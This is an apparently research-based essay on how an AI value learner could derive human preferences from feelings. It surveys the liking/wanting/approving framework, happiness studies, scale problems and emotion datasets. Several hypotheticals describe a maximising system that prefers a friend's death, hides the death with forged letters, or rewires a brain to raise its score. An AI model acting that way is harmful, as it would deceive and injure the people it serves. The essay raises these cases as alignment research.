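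The salt-deprived rats wanted something that turned out to be good for them and that they liked once they had it, whereas Alice wants a drug that she doesn't like at all. Behaviour looks much the same in both cases, so a sovereign that relied on behaviour would need other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

People can also fail to pursue what they want when no craving is involved. Sotala describes a test called "Less Is More", in which a child points to one of two trays, one holding two treats and the other five, and receives the treats on the tray they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five, though they understand the rule, and so get two. A machine that inferred their preferences directly from these choices would get the result that they prefer fewer treats. The researchers did not report how the children felt about losing, but the children were probably displeased.

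Economists and AI researchers often treat behaviour as a record of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes three assumptions behind this practice: that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that their preferences adequately represent their values. A drug craving challenges the third assumption even if the first two hold, because someone could pursue a drug with perfect consistency and still not value it.

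### Liking, wanting and approving

A framework for value learning, the problem of getting a machine to learn what people value, adds approving to Berridge's two types of preference, liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person experiences. Wanting is what makes her seek something out. Approving is her view of what she should do, given her goals and the kind of person she takes herself to be. Each type can be positive or negative, which gives eight combinations.

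| Liking | Wanting | Approving | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Experiencing love |
| + | + | − | Eating chocolate |
| + | − | + | Hobbies that people enjoy but rarely get round to |
| + | − | − | Eating foie gras |
| − | + | + | Running, just before the runner's high |
| − | + | − | Taking a drug one no longer enjoys |
| − | − | + | Working |
| − | − | − | Torture |

Several of the examples depend on the person, since plenty of people enjoy their work and some approve of foie gras. The table only has to show that each combination can occur, so knowing two of the signs is not enough to determine the third. The framework still allows the three types to influence one another, since people may enjoy something more when they approve of it.

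A machine usually cannot observe liking, wanting or approving directly, so the framework gives each an observable stand-in. The machine estimates liking from facial expressions, body language or questionnaires, infers wanting from the person's behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, and asks her what she approves of. A household robot might list the possible states of a living room, record its owner's facial expression in each one, watch which states she brings about, and ask her to rate numerically how much she approves of each.

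Each stand-in has its own weakness. Joy and distress can produce similar facial expressions, and people can lie about what they approve of, leave things out or not know. Inverse reinforcement learning might lead the machine to conclude that a dieter with little willpower wants as much sugar as possible. But having three stand-ins helps the machine detect some of its mistakes. If the dieter eats cake and says he shouldn't have, the machine can ask him about the conflict, which it couldn't have detected from his behaviour alone.

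The three types correspond to the first three rules: liking to the valence rule, wanting to the rule about what Alice seeks out, and approving to the rule about endorsement. Nothing in the framework corresponds to fit, which depends partly on facts outside the person. The proud granddaughter likes her pride, wants it and approves of it, so the sovereign can't tell from the framework that anything is wrong.

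Some readers of the proposal doubted that three types were enough. A soldier may obey an order that he doesn't like, want or approve of, which is a difficulty for a framework in which wanting has to come before every action. Another reader suggested adding what a person feels she deserves. Someone who suffered emotional abuse as a child may want to be happy but believe she has no right to be.

### Whether she endorses it

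Under the third rule, the sovereign asks Alice whether she wants to feel something, or predicts what she would answer on reflection. This separates her attitude to a feeling from the feeling itself, so the sovereign can keep her grief and reduce her craving. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The secret to happiness*, tested whether people are happier the more they feel the emotions they want to feel, pleasant or not. The researchers attributed this view to Aristotle. They contrasted it with the usual view in happiness research, that people are happier the more pleasant emotions they have.

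The 2,324 participants were from the United States, Brazil, China, Germany, Ghana, Israel, Poland and Singapore. All were university students, and 57.5% were women, according to Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds*. Participants rated how often they wanted to feel each of 18 emotions, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how often they actually felt each one, according to He and Sahi's *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* (2020). They also filled in standard questionnaires on life satisfaction and depressive symptoms.

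The researchers sorted the emotions into four families. One contained emotions that connect people, such as love and trust, and another contained hostile ones, such as anger and hatred. The other two contained emotions that go with new experiences, such as curiosity, and emotions that go with safety, such as calm and relief. For each person, the researchers calculated the gap between wanted and actual frequency, ignoring its direction:

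gap = |wanted − felt|

A person who wants to feel anger at 3 on the scale but feels it at 1 has a gap of 2, the same as a person who wants it at 1 but feels it at 3.

People with larger gaps reported lower life satisfaction and more depressive symptoms. This held for all four families, except that He and Sahi report no such link for love, trust and similar emotions in China and Ghana. Most participants wanted more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones than they had, so both predictions are the same for them. The predictions differ for people who wanted to feel worse. Mad in America reports that 11% wanted less love, empathy and similar emotions than they felt, and 10% wanted more anger, hatred and similar emotions. The pattern held for them too, and it remained when Tamir and colleagues controlled for how much people felt and wanted each emotion.

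These results support endorsement over valence, but they have important limits. The study measured participants' emotions without changing them, so the results may arise because satisfied people judge their feelings to be closer to what they want. Pleasant emotions were still associated with greater happiness on average. The list of emotions also left out sadness, guilt and fear, so the study covers Alice's anger but not her grief.

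In a newer study, *Positively Negative* (2026), Jinrui Liu and colleagues asked 352 people in the United States to choose between lives with different proportions of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Most turned down a life with no unpleasant feelings. The average ideal was 79.7% pleasant and 10.2% unpleasant. Silicon Canals, an online publication, notes in its report on the study that some people may have avoided the extreme option because it looked unrealistic.

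The researchers then compared ideals with experience in a sample of 638 people. They measured each person's affective balance, which is pleasant feeling minus unpleasant feeling, and let its relationship with life satisfaction differ above and below that person's ideal. A better balance went with higher satisfaction only below the ideal. People whose balance matched their ideal were the most satisfied. The researchers again took measurements at only one time, so the results cannot show whether matching the ideal makes people satisfied.

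Both studies suggest that a fixed plus or minus sign is the wrong kind of answer for many feelings. Whether Alice wants more anger depends on how much she already has. The sovereign could replace the term wᵢfᵢ in its sum with one that has a target:

−wᵢ|fᵢ − fᵢ*|

Here fᵢ* is how much of the feeling she wants, and wᵢ is always positive. More of the feeling raises the score up to fᵢ* and lowers it after that. The old negative sign is the special case where fᵢ* is zero, so more of the feeling always counts against a world. The old positive sign is the case where fᵢ* is higher than she can ever reach, so more always counts in favour. Liu and colleagues found that satisfaction stopped rising past the ideal, but not that it clearly fell, so the evidence supports the rise below the target better than the fall above it.

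A target also gives the sovereign a new way to go wrong, because it can close the gap by changing how much anger Alice wants to feel instead of how much she feels. Dorikka rules this out by assuming that Alice's preferences never change, but an ordinary person's preferences can.

Endorsement can also reflect things that Alice might not want to govern her life. In *Desired Emotions Across Cultures*, Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,328 people in eight cultural regions and found that they wanted emotions that suited their values. People who valued self-direction wanted more interest and excitement, and people who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear. The study found that these patterns did not depend on differences in what people actually felt. That is reassuring if Alice's values are really her own. But the woman who believes she has no right to be happy also has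 a view about which emotions she should have, and a sovereign that followed it would keep her miserable.

Alice endorses her pride in her grandfather now, but she probably wouldn't if she knew who had rescued the children. The sovereign must decide whether to ask the Alice who believes the story or an idealised Alice who knows the truth. The idealised Alice's answer will depend partly on whether the feeling fits the facts.

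### Whether it fits its occasion

Under the fourth rule, the sovereign observes the feeling, what it is about and what happened. In appraisal theories, sadness may come from a judgement that something has gone forever. A feeling fits if the judgement behind it is true. Alice's grief fits because her friend is dead, but her pride doesn't fit because her grandfather rescued nobody. Her anger fits if the landlord cheated her neighbour and cheating him was unjust.

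If sad music makes Alice sad about nothing in particular, there is no loss that would make her sadness fitting, yet it hardly seems a mistake. Her enjoyment could fit the quality of the music, but then the sovereign needs a standard for good music.

Fit has a factual part and an evaluative part. The sovereign can check the factual part without knowing Alice's preferences, and that is enough to settle the case of her grandfather. The evaluative part is harder. The appraisal researchers whom Sotala quotes point out that the death of a parent and the birth of a child can both make someone sad, if she sees the event as the loss of something she values. Whether a new mother's sadness fits therefore depends on how much she valued her old life. But the sovereign wanted a rule for feelings in order to find out what people value, and her sadness may be its best evidence that she has lost something.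 Using her values to judge whether that sadness fits would be circular.

A sovereign could avoid the circle by using other people as the standard. *Feeling right is feeling good* measured fit by comparing a person's emotions with the average pattern in her culture, using samples of 30 European Americans, 80 Koreans and 266 Belgians. A sovereign that adopted this standard would treat any unusual reaction as a mistake. *Is it okay to feel this way?* (Yeung, Roczniewska and Krys, 2024) used a related standard, what people think society expects them to feel. Among 301 participants in the United States, it found no evidence that people who matched these expectations were more satisfied with their lives. The most satisfied people rarely felt negative emotions but thought society expected them to feel such emotions often. This is evidence against using social expectations as a standard, but it doesn't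 bear much on whether grief fits a death, since the study compared people's emotions with norms and not with events.

Taken literally, the instruction to increase fitting feelings would also be dangerous. Suppose fitting grief has a weight of +1, and Alice's grief at a friend's death amounts to 7. If the friend's survival counts for 20, the world where he lives scores higher, by 20 to 7. But if it counts for only 5, the sovereign prefers the world where he dies, because his death causes Alice to feel fitting grief.

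Setting a target for grief removes this incentive. While the friend lives, the fitting amount of grief is 0, and after his death it is 7. If Alice feels the fitting amount, the grief term is zero in both worlds, and their scores differ only because her friend is alive in one and dead in the other. If he dies and a drug removes her grief, she falls short by 7 and the score drops. This matches her preference in the previous section for mourning over taking the drug. The sovereign still has to decide that 7 is the right amount, because that number is not one of the facts about the death.

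### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala proposes a way to derive values from feelings without first giving each feeling a positive or negative sign. The proposal draws on reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. The learner builds a value function, which estimates how much future reward each situation is likely to lead to.

Suppose a child finds comfort in other people's company. An invitation, a ringing doorbell and a table laid for guests all tend to lead to that comfort. Her brain groups such situations under a concept, perhaps friendship, and the concept itself comes to feel pleasant. In time she values friendship for its own sake, and may keep valuing it even if the original reward stops. On this account, human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received rewards, and the feelings attached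 to these concepts express at least part of the brain's value function.

Several findings fit this account. High-school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviour predicted how much they engaged in it. In a representative sample of American adults, feelings about nuclear power predicted support for it, independently of their general worldview. Feelings also spread between related concepts, much as a reinforcement learner passes value back to the situations that lead to a reward. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about zoos, and finally about anyone who might invite her to one.

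A machine built on the proposal would first identify what Alice finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank worlds. This would deal with her grief better than the valence rule does, because the bad feeling is attached to the concept of her friend's death, so the machine would try to prevent the death instead of the grief. Sotala also wants the machine to apply her values to its own actions, so that it would not rewrite her brain to make her happier if she would object.

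The proposal still has some of the valence rule's problems. The person who dreads invitations to the zoo has a strong negative feeling about a harmless concept, and the machine could not tell from the map alone that the feeling was a mistake. Sotala suggests that when the machine is unsure about a world, it could predict how much reward Alice would get from living there and how she would then come to value it. That would favour the world with the forged letters, in which a contented Alice never learns of her friend's death, unless the check on the machine's own actions ruled it out. The proposal also puts liking before wanting, because things we want without liking seem closer to compulsions. Sotala calls this only "a preliminary conjecture".

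In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin asks whether a machine should aim instead at a person's reward function, meaning her innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad when she learns what to value. She treats food and some kinds of company as good from the start, and injury as bad, but she has to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. Her reward function is in that sense more fundamental than her other values, which depend on her experience.

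Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person, rather than whether she would prefer it. A high-reward life does fairly well by this standard, because it would probably include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and new abilities if, as some researchers argue, making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

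But Butlin gives three reasons for doubt. First, in standard reinforcement learning, rewards come from outside the learner, but a person's brain has to generate its own reward signals. If the learner is really a part of the brain, electrical stimulation could produce a high-reward life. Second, it is unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, a very pleasant life in an experience machine is a high-reward life. That doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. Third, people seem to learn values through more than one system. If these systems use different reward functions, no single function is Alice's. If reinforcement learning is a poor model of people, she may not have a reward function.

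Brain stimulation is less of a problem for Sotala's proposal than for directly maximising reward, because Alice's concept of lying in a laboratory with electrodes in her head may carry a strongly negative feeling, however rewarding the electrodes would be. *Reward is not the optimization target* offers some support for distinguishing values from reward. It argues that reward shapes an artificial learner by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that the learner need not end up caring about reward itself. Applying this argument to people would need separate evidence, but if people are similar, their values are the result of past rewards.

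Butlin's point about several learning systems is more serious for Sotala, who admits that the brain may have more than one and that the proposal does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. One system may attach a good feeling to the drug while another attaches a bad one. The machine would then have a positive and a negative sign for the same concept, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other. *Human preferences as RL critic values* similarly treats preferences as the brain's learned estimates of reward. A commenter objects that such an estimate reflects how good something seems to a person at that moment, and that this does surprisingly little to help align a machine with her values.

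*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) still treated it as an open question in May 2026 what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people. Sotala's idea of attaching positive or negative signs to concepts is an improvement on attaching them to feelings, and it would still work if people turn out to have several reward functions. But it would then need a further rule for cases where those functions disagree, including the craving, where a rule was most needed.

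### Choosing a rule

More evidence would help the sovereign apply any of the four rules, by letting it measure pleasure more precisely or predict more accurately what Alice would endorse. Choosing between the rules also requires a judgement about what matters. Berridge's experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but not which one should count when they do. Sotala prefers liking because of an intuition about compulsions, which is such a judgement, though most people probably share it.

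The happiness studies rely on a similar judgement. They measure success mainly by life satisfaction, which is how a person rates her life as a whole, so a rule based on what she endorses might be expected to do well. If the researchers had instead added up how pleasant each moment was, the valence rule would have won by definition. The sovereign would have to decide which measure mattered more before using either to choose a rule.

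The system cannot avoid choosing a rule by leaving the choice to Alice, because it would still have to choose how to read her answer. If it asks her which rule she approves of, it is using endorsement. If it watches which rule she acts on, it is using behaviour. If it tries each rule and keeps the one that makes her feel best, it is using valence.

Cultures also differ on these questions, apparently more in the feelings people want than in those they have. According to *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to savour positive emotions and avoid negative ones, while Confucian traditions value a suitable balance between pleasure and pain over a life of maximum happiness. A programmer who chose the valence rule because it seemed neutral would be taking one side in this disagreement.

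DeepMind (2020) argues that technical work alone cannot settle which values to give a machine. Two sovereigns could agree on every fact about Alice's grief, including how much it hurts and how strongly she endorses it. The one that followed valence would give her the drug, and the one that followed endorsement would let her mourn.

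## Weighing different feelings against each other

Suppose the sovereign has settled on a rule and has the right sign for each of Alice's feelings. It can then rank two worlds if one is better for her on every feeling, but if there are twenty feelings that vary independently and never tie, the chance of that is 1 in 524,288. In nearly every comparison, Alice gains on some feelings and loses on others, so the sovereign needs to know how much of one feeling she would give up for one more unit of another. Economists call this exchange rate the marginal rate of substitution.

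In the earlier example, Alice's options were the coast (calm 5, nostalgia 6), the city (calm 8, nostalgia 1) and the job abroad (calm 2, nostalgia 8). If she wants more of both feelings, and a unit of nostalgia is worth w units of calm to her, the city comes first when w is below 0.6, the coast when w is between 0.6 and 1.5, and the job abroad when w is above 1.5. Knowing only that she wants more of both feelings therefore doesn't rule out any of the three.

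The sovereign may not need the exact rate. If it knows only that w lies between 0.7 and 1.3, it can choose the coast, though it can't rank the other two. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends considering representations of this kind, in which a world's utility is a range or a list of separate numbers, partly because people's values may have no exact exchange rate between them. A machine using such a representation would leave some pairs of worlds unranked, and would need another way to choose if no world clearly beat all the others.

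### A formula for combining three scores

The framework that separates liking, wanting and approving includes several ways to combine them. One gives each world a score out of 100 on each, L, W and A, and then calculates:

R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

The best possible R is 0, when all three scores are 100. Suppose that in one world Alice takes a drug that she enjoys and craves but strongly disapproves of taking, and in the other she leads a moderately good life without it.

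| World | L | W | A | Plain sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90 | 90 | 10 | 190 | −8,300 |
| Without the drug | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | −4,800 |

The world with the drug has the higher sum but the lower R, because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several moderate ones. The 90-point shortfall on approving squares to 8,100, while the 40-point shortfall on each score in the other world squares to only 1,600. The exchange rates therefore depend on where Alice starts. In the world with the drug, a small gain in approving raises R about nine times as much as an equal gain in liking, while in the other world the two gains raise R equally.

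The formula assumes that 100 is the ideal for all three scores, and that a shortfall of 40 in liking is exactly as bad as a shortfall of 40 in approving. It also assumes that an even set of scores is better than an uneven set with the same total. The framework takes this idea from economists' work on fairness between people. The case for it is weaker here because Alice has both the pleasure and the disapproval, whereas when one person gains at another's expense, the loser gets nothing in return.

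If one world scores higher than another on liking, wanting and approving, it also has a higher R, provided that no score goes above 100. Above 100, the ranking can reverse, because a liking score of 130 has the same effect on R as a score of 70. The sovereign could prevent this by rescaling each score so that the worst world gets 0 and the best gets 100, but the scores would then depend on which worlds it had included. Suppose two worlds score 60 and 90 for liking, and the sovereign adds a world so miserable that it would score −900 on the same scale. After rescaling, the original two score 96 and 99. Liking's contribution to the difference in R between them falls from 1,500 to 15, though Alice's feelings in each world would not have changed.

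The formula also doesn't let Alice's disapproval veto a world. A world that scores 100, 100 and 10 has an R of −8,100, which is higher than the −10,800 for a world that scores 40 on everything. The framework offers another rule for people who want a veto. In its worked example, which allows negative scores, if the lowest of the three scores is below −5, R is that score. Otherwise, R is the approving score if the approving score is below 0, and the average of all three scores if it isn't.

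According to the framework, this rule also preserves unanimous rankings, but on the most natural reading it doesn't. A world with scores of −4, −4 and −1 gets an R of −1. A world with scores of −3, −3 and 1 is better on all three, yet it gets a lower R of about −1.7, the average of its scores.

### The scale problem

These formulas need numbers that measure how strongly Alice feels, and her own reports may not provide them. Suppose she describes each day of a weekend as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", which the sovereign records as 1, 2 and 3. In one world she is pretty happy on both days. In another she is not too happy on Saturday and very happy on Sunday. Both worlds average 2, but the second would have a higher average if the sovereign recorded the same three answers as 1, 2 and 4.

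| Labels for the three answers | Average for (2, 2) | Average for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

Every row keeps the answers in the right order, but the rows differ in how large a step each answer represents. We can't tell from Alice's answers alone which row is right.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that this problem affects much of happiness research, where researchers compare groups' average happiness. A common method assumes that the feelings behind the answers follow a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang showed that the comparison is then secure only if the two groups' feelings are equally spread out. Otherwise, renumbering the feelings without changing their order can give the other group the higher average.

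For example, suppose one group has an average happiness of 1 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and another has an average of 0.8 and a variance of 2. If we replace each person's happiness h with eʰ, which stretches the top of the scale, each group's new average is e^(old average + variance/2). The first group now averages about 4.5 and the second about 6.0.

Bond and Lang used transformations they considered plausible to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research. They also tested whether different groups translate their feelings into answers in the same way, and consistently found that the groups do not.

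Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that relabelling can reverse a result only if a change makes people happier in one part of the scale and less happy in another. Replacing two pretty happy days with one bad day and one very happy day makes one day worse and the other better, so whether it is an improvement depends on the labels. Replacing just one of the pretty happy days with a very happy day is an improvement under any labels that keep the answers in order.

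The main example is whether Americans became happier as the country grew richer between 1973 and 2006. As income per person rose, fewer people said they were very happy, but fewer also said they were not too happy. The "very happy" share fell about twice as fast, so average happiness fell slightly if the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3. Average happiness rose if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

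Kaiser and Vendrik accept that such a difference might be plausible. But the original fall was not statistically significant, and the rise would not be either, even if the upper step counted for nothing. Bond and Lang had found significant reversals with a method that also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik consider such reversals highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them. They also argue that people probably treat the steps on these scales as roughly equal, though less so when there are only three options. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every characteristic they examined.

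Newer evidence supports part of each side. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran an experiment on how people use survey scales and found that the steps between points on the scale were only mildly uneven. They then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers, allowing for this much unevenness. The signs of the effects rarely changed, but their relative sizes were unreliable.

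An exchange rate is a relative size of this kind. Suppose a garden would take Alice from 1 to 2 on the happiness scale, and a shorter commute would take her from 2 to 3. If the steps on the scale are even, the two changes are worth the same. If the three levels are instead labelled 1, 2 and 4, the commute is worth twice as much as the garden, and if they are labelled 1, 2.5 and 3, the garden is worth three times as much as the commute. Both changes are good for her under all three labellings.

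Dorikka's sovereign sees Alice's feelings directly, so it doesn't need a questionnaire, but it still needs a unit to measure them in. If her feelings have an order but no natural size, seeing them more clearly won't provide one. Even if each feeling had a natural size, the sovereign would have to find out how many units of amusement make up for one unit of dread. It could offer her lotteries between worlds, as in the first section, but it would then be getting the numbers from her preferences, when the plan was to work out her preferences from her feelings.

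### Adding up a feeling over time

Feelings also rise and fall, so the sovereign has to turn hours or years of a feeling into one amount. The simplest way is to add up its strength at every moment. On this view, adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse, which psychologists call temporal monotonicity.

People often break this principle when they judge their own experiences. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice, using a different hand each time. In the short trial, they kept it in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

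Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. The students had also rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 by adjusting a row of lights. At 60 seconds, discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials, and it then fell by an average of 2.65 in the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the lights, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

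Suppose, to simplify, that discomfort is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 6 over the next half-minute. Adding up the discomfort at every second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. Averaging only the worst moment and the last one gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. Kahneman and colleagues found that this average, called the peak-and-end rule, predicts people's later judgements fairly well.

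The same pattern appeared in other studies. In one, people judged a stranger's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. They thought the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. Patients who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, judged it mainly by its worst and final moments, whether it had lasted 4 minutes or 69. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of different lengths, and length again had little effect on how they judged the clips afterwards.

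Kahneman and colleagues regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a towel instead. Most students correctly remembered that the long trial lasted longer, but on average they wrongly said it had caused less discomfort overall.

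Alice makes no mistakes in reasoning, so if she only wanted less pain, she would choose the short trial. But she might also care how an experience ends. Ariely and Loewenstein point to evidence that people prefer improving sequences in many areas, including payments and holidays. People might keep some of these preferences after reflection. Someone might reasonably want her life to get better rather than worse, even if both lives contained the same total happiness. Adding up the happiness at each moment can't represent this preference, because 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 have the same total.

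Remembering pain can also be unpleasant. If Alice will think about an operation for years, a gentler ending might reduce her total discomfort by making the memory less unpleasant, and the sovereign can include this reduction in the sum. It does not explain the students' choices, however, since Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the students were not accepting extra pain to have a better memory.

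Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor should add a period of milder pain to a procedure so that patients remember it more favourably. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but most who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one again. The researchers think there may be no simple answer to which preference should count. A sovereign that took its exchange rates from patients' memories would extend the procedure, while one that added up the pain in each moment would end it as soon as possible.

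### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

Economists have tested whether feelings give the same exchange rates as choices. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people, made up of patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. They described pairs of options and asked which people would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. Most people answered both questions, and on average the answers matched 83% of the time.

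One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 a year that allowed only 6 hours. The table covers people who answered both questions, except students who expected no difference in happiness.

| Group | Same job for both | Happier with sleep, would choose money | Happier with money, would choose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
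| National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Cornell students | 75% | 23% | 1% |

In nearly all of the mismatches, the choice favoured money, whereas careless errors should go in both directions about equally often. This tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute. When students chose between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake, only 5% of answers conflicted, with no clear direction.

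Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what people would choose. The students' choices also depended on sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status, even after accounting for expected happiness. But the choices were hypothetical, and people who answer both questions in a row may try to be consistent, so the true rate of agreement could be lower than 83%.

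Benjamin and the same three co-authors studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). Graduating medical students in the United States rank hospital training programmes, and a central system matches them to places. The system gives students good reason to rank programmes honestly, and they usually spend months deciding. Shortly after submitting their rankings, 561 students rated their top four programmes on nine features, such as prestige and social life. They also predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each programme, and where it would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

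The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature affected the students' choices and predictions. A higher estimate means the feature did more to move a programme up the ranking.

| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

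Dividing one number by another gives an exchange rate. In the students' choices, a point of prestige was worth about 1.6 points of social life. In their predictions of life satisfaction it was worth about 0.3, and in their predictions of happiness it was worth nothing. Suppose two programmes differ only in that one is 20 points higher on prestige and 20 points lower on social life. The prestigious programme comes out slightly ahead on the choice figures, but the sociable one comes out ahead on all three measures of well-being.

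False predictions can't explain this gap, because the researchers compared the students' choices with what the students themselves expected to feel. A willingness to accept a few hard years for a happier life later doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers combined expected happiness during training with expected happiness over the rest of the students' lives, weighting the two to fit the students' choices as closely as possible. Even this combined measure gave prestige a weight of only 0.3, against 2.6 for social life.

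The students may care about some things for reasons other than their own feelings. A student may want her partner to like the city even if this does little for her happiness. The sovereign then needs the separate terms for facts about the world, vⱼgⱼ. The survey questions may also have missed feelings such as pride, or the students may have valued prestige too highly. Some psychologists argue that people making a decision give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to factors that seem more rational. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and Benjamin and his co-authors don't say which exchange rates ought to count.

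Despite these differences, students often gave the higher rank to the programme they expected to make them happier. Two sets of weights can agree on most pairs of options if one option in each pair is better on most features. This makes happiness data more useful for choosing between two given options than for finding exact exchange rates. A sovereign choosing among an enormous number of worldlines has less protection against errors in the weights. If it gave prestige no weight, it would give up any amount of prestige for a tiny improvement in Alice's social life, and it would probably find a worldline that required this.

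Researchers can also ask people about exchange rates more directly. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million hypothetical choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of well-being, and estimated how much an extra point of each was worth relative to the others. This avoids inferring the rates from happiness ratings, but someone still has to decide which aspects to include and what a point of each one means.

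The answers may also depend on the life a person already has. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people more often chose the happy lives, and healthier people more often chose the healthy ones. The squared formula suggests the opposite, since it makes each extra point worth less as a score approaches 100. But Adler and colleagues compared different people, and those who care most about happiness may have arranged their lives to get more of it. To learn which way Alice's own exchange rates move, the sovereign would have to ask her the same question in several of the lives she might lead.

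## Training on recorded reactions and ratings

The first fix Dorikka mentions in *How do humans assign utilities to world states?* is to train the sovereign on an existing data set. To do this, developers collect situations, record how people react to them, fit a model that predicts reactions to new situations, and use its predictions as a score for a machine to maximise. Each step requires judgements, usually made by someone other than Alice.

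### Two data sets of viewers' feelings

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced two large collections of short videos. Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE) records which emotions a video evokes, and Video to Valence (V2V) records which of two videos is more pleasant.

| | VCE | V2V |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 61,046 | 26,670, all of them also in VCE |
| What people recorded | Which of 27 emotions they felt, and how strongly | Which of two videos was more pleasant |
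| People per video or pair | 12 to 15 | 9 |
| Best accuracy in 2022 | 68.9% | 86.7% on pairs, 44.6% on lists of three or four |
| Random guessing | 11.1% | 50% on pairs, 17% on lists |

Student members of the team collected situations by taking video clips from Reddit and Instagram. They chose forums and hashtags that seemed likely to evoke emotions, such as forums for funny animals, car accidents and sad stories. The clips last about 14 seconds on average, and the researchers removed the sound so that models would respond to the events rather than to a soundtrack. The resulting dataset covers animals and accidents much better than careers or marriages.

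About 400 people, mostly in the United States, recorded their reactions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They first had to pass a test. One question asked what someone might feel on seeing another person stub a toe, and the correct answer was empathetic pain, not awe, excitement or calmness. The test mainly checked that people were paying attention, but it also meant the researchers had decided what a normal reaction was before anyone recorded one.

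For V2V, the researchers asked workers which video other workers would find more pleasant, and told them to use their own taste only if they were uncertain. They kept a pair of videos only if at least eight of the nine workers agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes the cases in which people differ. If Alice has unusual tastes, those are the cases a sovereign would most need to learn about.

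The third step is to fit a model. On VCE, a model's first choice counts as correct if it is among the three emotions that people reported most strongly. A program that always answered "amusement" would be right 35.7% of the time, so the best model's 68.9% is a real improvement, but a less impressive one than the comparison with random guessing suggests. One of the models became more accurate as the researchers gave it more videos, but they had to double the number of videos for each similar gain.

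The V2V models give each video x a single number f(x), and turn the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A is more pleasant than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f(A) − f(B)))

If f(A) is 2 and f(B) is 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being the more pleasant video. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible. The result is a utility function over video clips, so the fourth step needs no further work. A machine could look for whatever has the highest f.

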